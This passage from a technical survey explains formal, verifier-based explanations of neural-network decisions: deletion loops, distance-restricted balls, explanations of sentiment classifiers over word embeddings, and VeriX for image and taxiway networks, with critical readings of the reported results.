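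*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) found that the solving speed of an exact MILP verifier seemed to depend mainly on the number of unstable neurons, along with the total number of variables. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a query will take. The same network can be easy to explain within a small ball but infeasible to explain over the whole domain.

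### Using a robustness tool

The restricted query is a standard robustness query with some inputs fixed. Marques-Silva calls a solution to this query a *constrained adversarial example*. In a tool that accepts a separate interval for each input, a user can fix feature i by setting both ends of its interval to vᵢ.

Huang and Marques-Silva list what a tool needs to be able to do for the deletion loop to return an abductive explanation:

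- It must let the user hold chosen features at their exact values.
- Every adversarial example it reports must be real, meaning that it lies in the ball and gets a different class.
- Whenever an adversarial example exists, it must report one.

A tool that fails the second requirement can make the explanation larger than necessary. Wrongly reporting that no adversarial example exists is more serious, because the loop may then return an insufficient set.

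Reusing robustness tools means that explanations become faster to compute whenever those tools get faster, and the field has put a lot of work into them. The approach also extends to other kinds of model, because Huang and Marques-Silva's loop needs only a robustness tool that meets the three requirements. Earlier methods needed a logical encoding written for each type of classifier.

A robustness tool can also accept the unrestricted query as a very large box, because a ball under the maximum norm limits each feature to an interval, and a feature domain with a lower and an upper end is also an interval. A small ball makes the tool more likely to finish. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of faster, specialised verifiers when they published their method, but they didn't test them because their program relied on adding and removing constraints between queries without starting again.

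### How far unrestricted explanations have got

Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They encoded the unrestricted query for the MILP solver CPLEX and for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. On their twelve tabular data sets, CPLEX took less than a second per explanation on average. SMT solving was usually slower, and on one data set it could not explain every sample within the time limit.

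The subset-minimal explanations were large, containing 60.5% of the features on average across the twelve data sets. On the *australian* data set, which has 14 features, they ranged from one feature to all 14.

For images, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX took about 53 seconds on average to find an explanation, which contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The SMT solvers didn't find any within an hour. The loop checks one pixel per question, so CPLEX averaged less than a tenth of a second per question. The networks were tiny, and much of the time was due to the number of questions.

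In more recent work on unrestricted explanations, Gomes and colleagues try to recover some of the simplicity that a ball would provide. They first use interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron, given exact values for the fixed features and full domains for the free ones. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, the loop can free the feature being tested without calling the MILP solver.

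In Gomes and colleagues' small network, interval arithmetic is enough to free x₂ while x₁ stays at 0.7. The first hidden neuron then lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. The score of class 1 is therefore between 1.1 and 1.7, and that of class 2 between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so class 1 always has the higher score. When the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and can overestimate the true ranges. Gomes and colleagues then pass the tighter bounds to the solver and remove the 0-or-1 variable of every neuron that the bounds show to be stable.

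They compared this with the original method on networks of 3 to 8 layers with 3 to 16 neurons each. Both methods produce the same explanations. For five of the fourteen comparisons, the table shows the total time taken to explain all the inputs.

| Data set (features) | Network | Inputs explained | Original method | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (60) | 6 layers of 8 | 21 | 17 s | 32 s |
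| Sonar (60) | 8 layers of 12 | 21 | 161 s | 59 s |
| Digits (64) | 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s |
| MNIST (784) | 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| MNIST (784) | 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |

The largest saving was about 89%, on Digits. On small networks the extra calculations often took more time than they saved. Even in the best MNIST result, an explanation took about two minutes for a network with fewer than 50 hidden neurons.

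The total times are a better guide than the solver times that Gomes and colleagues also report. In the last row of the table, the solver time is 9,152 seconds with the original method and 0.13 seconds with theirs. But interval arithmetic can never show that a feature has to stay fixed, so every pixel in an explanation requires at least one call to the solver. For 20 images, 0.13 seconds is an average of 6.5 milliseconds per image for all of these calls. Unless the explanations were very small, the reported 0.13 seconds probably excludes part of the work.

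The share of 0-or-1 variables they removed is more informative. Using the feature domains alone, they could remove between 0 and 23%, depending on the network. Taking the fixed features into account raised this to between 32 and 68%. Fixing features thus makes many neurons stable even when the free features can take any value, as in the last two rows of the neuron table.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, cut a feature's domain into as many as three slices and simplify the network separately within each. A set of features is sufficient over the whole domain only if it is sufficient in every slice, so every slice must be checked. Slicing reduced explanation time by over 40% for deeper networks on some data sets, but on smaller networks the overhead often outweighed the gain. A distance restriction is like checking only the slice around the input, so the explanation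 may not hold in the others.

Kolárik and colleagues reduce the number of cases directly by holding selected neurons in the mode they have at the explained input. This makes the query easier but can shrink the region that the explanation covers. The region is again limited for speed, but by the neurons' modes instead of a distance from the input. Their explanations are formulas that can express relations between features, which makes them more general than sets of fixed features. With this method they explained deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle.

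### How far a ball extends the reach

Huang and Marques-Silva explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks from a system called ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, about fifteen times as many ReLUs as the largest networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments. Huang and Marques-Silva ran the deletion loop on a two-core machine with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. Each explanation took five calls to Marabou, one per input feature.

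The median time for an explanation was 27 seconds at ε = 0.05 and 494 seconds at ε = 0.1. Doubling the radius thus increased the median time about eighteenfold, and the larger radius took longer for 116 of the 135 inputs. One would expect this kind of growth if many more neurons had become unstable, but Huang and Marques-Silva didn't report how many were unstable, so we can't tell from their data whether that was the cause.

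Some explanations took much longer at the smaller radius. For one input, the loop needed 1,111 seconds at ε = 0.05 and kept one feature fixed, but needed 46 seconds at ε = 0.1 and kept four fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva explain such cases by the number of freed features. Each freed feature gives the verifier more inputs to search in every later query, and fixing the feature again avoids this. A larger ball can therefore make the whole run faster if it leads to more counterexamples, and so to more fixed features.

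The experiment shows that restricting the verifier to a ball can make networks with hundreds of ReLUs feasible to explain, but it used only five inputs, so it doesn't test how the method scales with input size. A digit image would take 784 calls. At the median time for ε = 0.05, roughly five seconds per call, that would be more than an hour, and the calls could well be harder with so many free features. For inputs with many features, Huang and Marques-Silva also adapted the QuickXplain algorithm, which can free whole groups of features with one call. They didn't use it here because with five features it would have needed more calls than the simple loop.

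The jump from 20 to 300 ReLUs doesn't measure the effect of the ball alone either, because the two experiments used different solvers, networks and data. Huang and Marques-Silva didn't run Marabou on the same networks without a restriction. Refaeli and colleagues did use the same network for both settings in their heart-disease experiment, and the fixed-order deletion loop was hardly faster in the small ball than over the full range. That comparison may understate the ball's effect, because the ball didn't limit the categorical features, and the loop freed more features inside the ball, which made its later queries larger.

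The case for the restriction is stronger for methods based on bound propagation, because their estimates get tighter as the input intervals get narrower. Verifiers in the CROWN family, which Refaeli and colleagues describe as state of the art, use bound propagation to compute provable bounds on every neuron. *FAME* used similar bounds to compute explanations within perturbation regions for a ResNet, a deep image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These explanations are close to minimal, but not always minimal.

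### Why the worst case stays hard

Bassan and colleagues prove that restricting inputs to a ball doesn't change the worst-case complexity of finding a smallest sufficient set. Their argument also shows why a single verifier query can remain hard.

They start from a logical formula whose variables are each true or false. A ReLU network can compute such a formula exactly when its inputs are all 0 or 1. The difficulty is that a real-valued feature could also be 0.4 or 7, and the network might do something unintended there. So they add neurons that compute, for each feature,

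| |x − ½| − ½ |

This quantity is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere else. These neurons are connected to the output so that a positive value for any feature forces the network to keep its original prediction. A counterexample must therefore consist only of 0s and 1s, and finding one means solving the logical problem.

When every feature is 0 or 1, all other inputs are at distance 1 from the explained input under the maximum norm, so a ball with ε greater than 1 contains every possible counterexample. The restricted and unrestricted queries then have the same answer for every choice of fixed features and are equally hard.

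A smaller radius doesn't avoid the problem, because the units of the features are arbitrary. Dividing every feature value by 1,000 and multiplying the weights on the inputs by 1,000 leaves the network's decisions unchanged, but a ball of radius 0.0011 then contains every possible counterexample. Whether a radius is small depends on how sharply the network responds to its inputs.

A small enough radius makes the queries easy for any trained network, as long as no neuron is exactly at its switching point at the explained input. Every neuron is then stable inside the ball of that radius, so the whole network is linear there and the verifier can answer without splitting into cases. But in a ball that small, the explanation may well be empty.

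## How do optimal robust explanations work for text?

A distance restriction on text needs a way to measure how far one word is from another, because words have no numerical values that can change by a small amount. La Malfa and colleagues used *word embeddings*, which turn each word into a list of numbers that the network processes in place of the word. They let the free words of a text vary only within a limited region of the embedding space.

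### The region around a word

La Malfa and colleagues worked on sentiment analysis, in which a network decides whether a review or a tweet is positive or negative. They trained the word embeddings on the same task, which tends to place words that indicate the same sentiment close together. Each embedding had five coordinates, so the network received a 50-word text as 250 numbers. The features are still the words, so fixing a word fixes all five of its coordinates, and freeing it lets all five vary.

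They defined two regions for a free word:

- The *ε-ball* contains every point within distance ε of the word's embedding.
- The *k-nearest-neighbour box* is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k words closest to the original word.

Each free word has its own region. Under the maximum norm, the balls around the separate words are equivalent to one ball around the whole text. Under the sum or Euclidean norm, they allow more variation than one ball would, because the distance limit applies to each free word separately.

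Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates and placed *good* at (0.6, 0.2), *fine* at (0.4, 0.3) and *great* at (0.9, 0.1). The box around these three words runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. It contains many points that don't correspond to any word, such as the corner (0.9, 0.3). A tighter shape around the three words would leave that corner out, but a box gives the verifier a simple interval for each coordinate.

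The ε-ball comes from work on images, where ε limits the change in a pixel's brightness. Robustness research on text had largely moved on to regions based on word replacements. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), for example, computed an interval for each input coordinate from the allowed replacements and propagated these intervals through the network. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments because they found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and verification was faster.

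The embedding also affects how much a verifier can prove. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) found that interval bounds were too loose to verify most texts unless the network had been trained for verification, possibly because the regions were so large. Switching to an embedding that places synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart increased the number of verified examples by up to 33.2%.

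### The cheapest sufficient set

The user gives each word w a positive cost C(w). An optimal robust explanation, in La Malfa and colleagues' sense, is a sufficient set S with the lowest possible total cost:

minimise Σ C(w) over the words w in S, subject to S being sufficient

If all words have the same cost, an optimal explanation is a smallest one. Whatever the costs, it is subset-minimal, because removing a superfluous word would lower the total cost. The user can assign higher costs to certain words, such as names, to discourage their use in the explanation without forbidding them.

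Finding even an approximately smallest set is hard in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues proved that, for n features, finding a set within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For a text of 100 words, that factor is about 10.

### Why the free words need a limit

La Malfa and colleagues expected unrestricted explanations of text to include every word because the embedding space is continuous. Without a limit, a free word could move far from every real word. A network trained on real words may behave arbitrarily there, so one free word may be enough to change the class.

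Their example is the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". With ε-balls, its smallest explanation contains all ten words at ε = 0.1. The smallest explanation never shrinks as the radius grows, so it is also the whole review without a distance restriction.

That conclusion depends on treating every point in the space as a possible value. The domain could instead be the vocabulary, so that a free word could become any other word but nothing else. La Malfa and colleagues didn't test this version. Explanations might still be long, since a free word could become *terrible* or *superb*, but the example doesn't show whether they would be.

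### Building the explanation from counterexamples

La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms. The first follows Ignatiev and colleagues and collects counterexamples. For each one, it records which words differ from the original text. As with contrastive sets, every sufficient set must contain at least one of those words. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find the cheapest set of words that includes at least one word from every recorded set. At the start nothing is on record, so this is the empty set.
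2. Ask the verifier whether this set is sufficient.
3. If it is, return it.
4. If not, record the words that the counterexample changes and go back to step 1.

No sufficient set has a lower cost than the one returned, because every sufficient set includes a word from each recorded set, and the algorithm has chosen the lowest-cost set that does so.

In an invented example, a classifier labels the four-word review *a truly dull film* negative by a margin of 1. Freeing *a* can reduce the margin by up to 0.2, *truly* by 0.6, *film* by 0.7 and *dull* by 1.5, and freeing several words adds their reductions together. Each word counts equally toward the size of an explanation.

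| Round | Recorded sets | Set to check | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the empty set | counterexample that changes *dull* |
| 2 | {dull} | {dull} | counterexample that changes *truly* and *film* |
| 3 | {dull}, {truly, film} | {dull, truly} | proved |

This run is short because each counterexample changes few words. A verifier could also return a counterexample that changes all the free words. The first recorded set would then contain every word of the review, and fixing *a* would be enough to satisfy it. The algorithm might then check each of the four words separately before trying any pair, so the run would need at least six checks.

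For large ε or k, the basic version often failed to finish. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a search for *sparse adversarial attacks*, which are counterexamples that change as few words as possible. The search changes a given number of randomly chosen words, using the network's gradient to pick the direction, and keeps the attempts that alter the prediction. It repeats this with one word fewer each time until it reaches its limit on attempts. These attacks reduce the number of calls to the verifier, and the small sets they produce narrow down the candidates faster. They can't prove that a set is sufficient, so the verifier still has to confirm the final answer.

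### Searching for the largest set of free words

The second algorithm looks for the words that can be free. If it finds a set of free words with the highest possible total cost, the remaining words form a cheapest explanation. La Malfa and colleagues took it from work by Dillig and colleagues on logical formulas. It explores a tree of choices:

1. Pick a candidate word and try to free it along with the words that are already free.
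2. If the verifier confirms the prediction, drop every candidate that can no longer join the free words, and continue with the rest.
3. Afterwards, go back and explore the alternative in which the word stays fixed.
4. Abandon a branch as soon as freeing all its remaining candidates couldn't beat the best result so far.

On the four-word review, the algorithm might free *a* first. It then rules out freeing *dull*, because 0.2 and 1.5 together exceed the margin of 1. Next it frees *truly*, which leaves too little margin to free *film*. Two words are now free, and the explanation is {dull, film}. The algorithm then searches for three words that could be free together, finds none, and returns this explanation.

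The deletion loop is equivalent to following only the first branch of this tree. Searching the other branches too guarantees the lowest cost, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What the experiments found

La Malfa and colleagues took 40 texts from each of three collections: film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), tweets, and longer film reviews from IMDB. Half of the texts were positive and half negative. They deliberately included very one-sided texts and difficult ones, such as those with double negations, so the selection wasn't random. The texts had between 10 and 50 words, or up to 100 for IMDB.

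The networks were small, with three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. The verifiers were Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones, which Neurify handled better.

Many explanations computed with boxes were short and fitted the sentiment of the text. Some exposed a network's mistakes. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation showed that the network relied on *not* and missed the double negation. Explanations of less accurate networks sometimes contained words with no obvious connection to sentiment, such as *film* and *and*.

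For ε-balls, La Malfa and colleagues report the following explanation lengths and running times. The times appear to be in seconds.

| ε | Explanation length (words) | Time, largest free set | Time, hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 63.70 ± 63.69 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 339.96 ± 334.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 |

The ± values make more sense as half the distance between the smallest and largest values than as standard deviations. It would be a remarkable coincidence for nearly all the times to have a standard deviation almost equal to their mean. On the first reading, the lengths would run from 0 to 10 words at ε = 0.01, from 1 to 10 at 0.05 and from 5 to 10 at 0.1. The longest hitting-set run would have taken 7,099 seconds, just under the two-hour limit that La Malfa and colleagues used for such runs.

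On this reading, 5, 5.5 and 7.5 are midpoints, not averages. The longest explanation has ten words, probably the full text, at every radius, and only the shortest one grows. The table would then not show how long a typical explanation is. Either way, the time clearly increases. The slowest run of the largest-free-set search took 16 seconds at ε = 0.01 and about 85 minutes at ε = 0.1.

La Malfa and colleagues also give times for five individual texts, chosen to show the benefit of sparse attacks.

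| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Largest free set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.66 s | 8.67 s | 47.56 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 114.99 s | 10.49 s | 0.44 s |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 2 h | 79.2 s | 0.79 s |
| A tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | over 2 h | 1,520.80 s | 0.44 s |
| A tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | over 2 h | 159.11 s | 930.83 s |

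The attacks made the hitting-set method about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish on the other three. Neither algorithm was always better, perhaps because they start differently. The hitting-set method starts with no fixed words and adds them as it finds counterexamples, which suits short explanations. The other algorithm starts with every word as a candidate for freeing. If hardly any word can be free, it can drop almost all the candidates at once and finish in under a second.

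### A test of Anchors

*Anchors*, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, also explains a prediction by a set of words that should be sufficient for it. It tests a set by keeping those words and sampling replacements for the others. The set's *precision* is the probability that the prediction stays the same. La Malfa and colleagues used a verifier to check whether high-precision sets were also sufficient within the nearest-word boxes.

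| Network | Data | k | Mean precision | Sets that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues find the gap surprising because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors samples. They add that Anchors was never designed to give such a guarantee. Their method can repair an Anchors explanation by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to make it sufficient.

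But the two tests cover different inputs. Anchors uses a language model to suggest replacements, so it tries real words. The verifier also searches the points between words. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the prediction changes when the coordinates add up to more than 1.1. The sums are 0.8 for *good*, 0.7 for *fine* and 1.0 for *great*, so none of the three words changes the prediction. The corner (0.9, 0.3) adds up to 1.2, so the verifier would return it as a counterexample, although no text corresponds to it.

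If a set of words is sufficient within the boxes, no combination of replacements from the k nearest words can change the prediction, so a proof for the boxes also holds for real text. A failed check is harder to interpret. Some Anchors explanations may fail for real replacements that the sampling missed, since a precision of 0.996 still allows four failures in a thousand. Others may fail only at points in the box that aren't words. La Malfa and colleagues don't report how many fall into each group, so we can't tell from the low percentages what share of Anchors explanations hold up against actual word changes.

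Trying every combination of real replacement words is rarely possible. Ten free words with 15 options each already give more than 500 billion texts. A faster check would be to replace each point in a counterexample with the nearest word and run the network on the result. If the prediction still changes, the failure is real; otherwise, other replacements might still change it.

By La Malfa and colleagues' definition, the k nearby words only determine where the sides of the box lie, and a free word can take any value inside it. In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues instead describe the box as a choice among a finite set of nearby words and call the space "intrinsically discrete". If that were right, every counterexample would be a real sequence of words, and the Anchors result would be much stronger.

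Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions and language the *embedding gap*. They studied networks that receive one embedding for a whole sentence, and they report that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Shrinking an ε-ball makes it easier to verify but leaves fewer sentences inside. Boxes built around reworded versions of a sentence did better on both counts. But the embedding can also put a sentence with a different meaning inside the box. If verification succeeds, the network gives both sentences the same class, which is wrong for one of them. The study is about robustness, but an explanation that uses such regions has the same problems.

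### Checking for reliance on protected words

La Malfa and colleagues also use explanations to detect bias. The user names some *protected* words that should not affect the decision, such as the name of a film's director. Following Darwiche and Hirth, they call a decision biased if changing only the protected words, within the allowed region, can change the prediction. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient set contains a protected word.

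To test this, they give each protected word a higher cost than all the unprotected words together. If the lowest-cost explanation still contains a protected word, every sufficient set contains at least one. However, a yes-or-no answer takes only one call to the verifier, with all the unprotected words fixed and the protected ones free. This is enough because if any sufficient set contains no protected words, the set of all unprotected words is sufficient too.

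One of La Malfa and colleagues' examples is the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". At ε = 0.05, every sufficient set includes *Derrida*, so moving the embedding of that word alone by at most 0.05 can change the class. This proves that the network is sensitive to the word, but it's weaker evidence of a bias about Derrida. The explanation has seven of the ten words, including *or* and *by*, and the paper doesn't report whether every sufficient set includes those words too. If so, the more natural conclusion is that the whole prediction is close to the boundary between the classes.

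The result also depends on the region. In a review that mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, excluding the names was impossible with boxes around the 375 nearest words, a much larger k than the 15 or 25 used in most of the paper's other experiments. A larger k, like a larger radius, can change a verdict from unbiased to biased but not the reverse, so a decision that passes at k = 15 may fail at 375. As in the Anchors test, the failure may come from a point in the region that does not correspond to a name or any other word.

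For a single protected word, you can avoid this last problem without a verifier by running the network on the text once for each of the 375 replacements. The four words in the two names have about 20 billion combinations, so some kind of search or proof becomes necessary again.

### Longer texts and transformers

The most far-reaching verified explanations of text so far come from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, in which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) present VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify IMDB reviews, and explained its decisions on reviews of more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), padded to 1,000. La Malfa and colleagues had stopped at 100 words.

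VeriX+ looks for a subset-minimal set of tokens, as the deletion loop does, instead of the optimal one. Two changes make the loop faster and its results smaller. First, VeriX+ tests tokens in batches and splits a batch only when the verifier can't confirm that all of it can be free. Second, it tries to free the least sensitive tokens first, which it finds by computing how far the network's output could drop if only one token varied within the ball.

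| Order of tokens | Procedure | Mean explanation size | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sensitivity measure | one at a time | 20.0 tokens | 161.2 s |
| Earlier sensitivity measure | in batches | 20.0 tokens | 30.6 s |
| Computed bounds | in batches | 15.0 tokens | 37.3 s |

One example review contains the words "one of the more intelligent children's movies to hit theaters this year". Fixing *intelligent* and *movies* is enough to keep the positive classification while the embeddings of the other words vary within the allowed distance.

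Wu, Li and colleagues excluded explanations of 50 tokens or more from the averages to focus on meaningful ones. The average over all reviews would be higher, and they don't report how many explanations they excluded.

The region is also an ε-ball, with ε = 0.05 and Euclidean distance, so the free tokens range over points near their embeddings rather than over a chosen set of replacement words. A ball that small may contain no other word at all. The size of the region is not entirely clear, because their definition limits the combined change of all the free tokens to 0.05, but their pseudocode allows each token to move by 0.05 separately. With 985 free tokens, the pseudocode allows a combined change of up to about 1.57.

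Verifiers for transformers are still improving, with work such as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). Bassan and colleagues avoid verification by training a classifier to output a set of words along with its prediction. During training, the network processes each text a second time with the words outside this set replaced, for example by a mask symbol, and is penalized if its prediction changes. This is much faster than searching for a set after training, but it does not prove that the resulting set is sufficient.

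Even with better verifiers, the regions would not cover the same point made in a differently structured sentence, because both the balls and the boxes keep the number and order of words and only replace each word in its place. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska later raised a similar objection to robustness research on text in general. *The King is Naked* (2021) argues that the notion of robustness borrowed from images covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena, and that models robust in this sense can still fail on more complex ones.

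VeriX+ also doesn't yet scale to large language models, which Wu, Li and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the problem itself.

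## How does VeriX explain what an image network relies on?

A distance restriction suits images better than text, because a pixel's brightness is a number and every value in its range gives a possible pixel. VeriX, Wu and colleagues' program for images, runs the deletion loop over the pixels and uses the verifier Marabou for each query. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so with the maximum norm and ε = 5%, every free pixel can get lighter or darker by up to 0.05.

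### The definition

Let A be the fixed pixels of an image x and B the free ones. A is a robust explanation if every image x′ that agrees with x on A satisfies

‖x_B − x′_B‖ₚ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

The left side of the formula is the perturbation ball. The formula also adds δ, the change in output that the user will accept. For a classifier, δ is 0, so the class must not change and the formula becomes the usual distance-restricted one. A regression network returns a quantity, such as a distance in metres, and will rarely return exactly the same number for a slightly different image, so the user has to choose a positive δ. A set that is sufficient for one δ is also sufficient for any larger one.

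An "optimal" explanation is again only subset-minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its pixels, along with those in B, lets the output change by more than δ. Wu and colleagues consider finding the smallest set too computationally demanding for images, so they try to approximate it by choosing a good order in which to check the pixels.

### A nine-pixel example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the loop on an input with nine pixels, assuming an answer from the verifier at each step.

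| Pixel tested | Pixels already free | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | proved | free |
| 2 | 1 | proved | free |
| 3 | 1, 2 | proved | free |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample | fixed |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample | fixed |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | proved | free |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | proved | free |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | counterexample | fixed |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | proved | free |

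The explanation is {4, 5, 8}, and each of these pixels comes with an image that the network puts in another class. In the image for pixel 8, pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 can each differ from the original by at most ε, while pixels 4, 5 and 9 keep their values. Pixel 8 must have changed, because VeriX had already proved that such changes to the other five alone can't alter the class. Setting pixel 8 back to its original value therefore restores the original class.

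So for every fixed pixel there are two images that differ only in that pixel and get different classes. Wu and colleagues call the misclassified one a *counterfactual*. It costs nothing extra, since the verifier returns it anyway. (If a query runs out of time, the pixel stays fixed but has no such image.)

The class of a pixel's counterfactual suggests which alternative the pixel helps to rule out. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues mark the pixels whose counterfactuals the network classifies as 8, 5 or 2. These labels partly depend on which counterfactual the verifier finds, because the same pixel may have others in different classes.

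If a VeriX explanation at ε = 5% includes a black pixel, slightly brightening that pixel, together with slight changes to the free pixels, can change the prediction. This is weaker than showing that the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network uses certain black pixels to rule out a 0 or a 3, and they illustrate the idea behind VeriX with a 2 that might become a 7 without its bottom stroke. But at ε = 5%, no black pixel can turn white, and the counterfactual still looks like a 2 with faint noise.

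### Why the order matters

VeriX tests the least sensitive pixels first. It measures sensitivity by replacing one pixel and recording how much the network's confidence in the predicted class c drops:

sensitivity of pixel i = f_c(x) − f_c(x with pixel i replaced)

For traffic signs, the replacement value is 0. For digits, it is 1 minus the pixel's value, because most background pixels are already 0 and setting them to 0 would change nothing.

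As in the three-feature classifier, freeing a pixel early can use up margin that later pixels need, but freeing an insensitive pixel should use up little. Wu and colleagues compared the sensitivity order with 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images (handwritten digits). The sensitivity order nearly always gave a smaller explanation, often a much smaller one.

The order also affects which pixels end up in the explanation. Sensitive pixels come last, when little margin remains, so the loop tends to keep them fixed. Wu and colleagues find the resulting pictures much more sensible than those from random orders. But if the verifier always reaches an answer, a random order gives an equally valid explanation of the same prediction, because it is also sufficient and subset-minimal. Much of the pictures' sensible appearance therefore comes from the sensitivity scores, which carry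 no guarantee.

*FAME* raises the related objection that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. I think this is more a practical problem than a logical one, since a bad order can make an explanation larger but not wrong. *FAME* avoids the problem by bounding the combined effect of a group of features, so it can free them together without testing them one at a time.

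### Results on digits and traffic signs

The digit network had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and was 92% accurate. The other network was convolutional and recognised the ten most common signs in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with 94% accuracy.

| Images | ε | Order | Mean explanation size | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | sensitivity | 180.6 of 784 pixels (23%) | 175 s |
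| MNIST | 5% | random | 294.2 of 784 pixels (38%) | 157 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | sensitivity | 357.0 of 1,024 pixels (35%) | 854 s |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | random | 383.5 of 1,024 pixels (37%) | 814 s |

The sensitivity order made the digit explanations 39% smaller but the traffic-sign explanations only 7% smaller. It was also slightly slower, perhaps because freeing more pixels makes the later queries harder.

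For traffic signs, most of the fixed pixels were on the sign itself, such as the arrow of "keep right" or the number in "50 mph". For signs with an irregular dark symbol, such as "road work", the fixed pixels were mainly on the white area around the symbol. The explanations of digits were more scattered and included many pixels in the black background.

These two networks were small, and perhaps neither had more ReLUs than the largest network Ignatiev and colleagues explained, which had 20 hidden neurons. Wu and colleagues describe their convolutional network as much more complicated than those earlier ones, and it does have more layers and ten classes instead of two. But they list no activation function for its convolutional layers. If those layers have none, the network's only ReLUs are the 20 in its last hidden layer.

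Wu and colleagues also timed VeriX on larger networks at ε = 3%. With 30 neurons in each hidden layer instead of ten, the time to explain a digit rose from 161 to 616 seconds. With a convolutional network, explaining a digit took 83 minutes and explaining a traffic sign took 3.6 hours. For much larger networks, they switched to a faster verifier that can't always reach an answer.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

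The regression example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. Its input is a picture from a camera on the right wing, cropped and reduced to 27 × 54 greyscale pixels. On the test set, its estimates were off by 0.82 metres on average.

At ε = 5%, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and the more distant edge line, but they also included part of the bare surface at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. The network did well on the six pictures they show, with errors between 0.02 and 0.20 metres.

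The VeriX paper doesn't report the δ it used, which limits how far the network's estimate can move, so it's unclear what the proofs guarantee. A limit of 10 centimetres would be useful for steering, but a limit of 5 metres would not.

The guarantee doesn't support their further conclusion that modest changes, such as a different brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. It covers only images in which every fixed pixel keeps its exact value, and a change in the weather would also alter the fixed pixels on the centreline. The verifier could cover such a change only by proving that the estimate holds with all the pixels free, and the explanation would then be empty.

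### One digit from 100% to 1%

Wu and colleagues explained one handwritten 0 at radii of 100%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, then 5%. They combined the results in one map, where the colour of each pixel shows the largest radius ε at which that pixel was free.

At ε = 100%, the ball contains every possible image, because no pixel can change by more than the full range from black to white. The pixels free at this radius are those left out of an unrestricted explanation. As ε falls, more pixels become free, and the ones still fixed at 5% are the most sensitive. The shape of the 0 is visible in the pattern. At 1% every pixel can be free, because no change that small alters the prediction.

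The map covers both kinds of explanation for one image and lets users see how much the result depends on ε before they choose a value. Wu and colleagues recommend it for this purpose.

Such a map makes sense only if a pixel that is free at one radius stays free at every smaller one. Separate runs of the deletion loop don't ensure this, since the explanation can change completely between two radii. A simple way to ensure it is to start each run with all the pixels that were free at the previous, larger radius, and test only the rest. This is safe because a sufficient set remains sufficient when the ball shrinks. But the explanation at 5% then depends on choices made at 100%, and a fresh run might find a smaller one. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they combined their runs.

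### The comparison with Anchors and LIME

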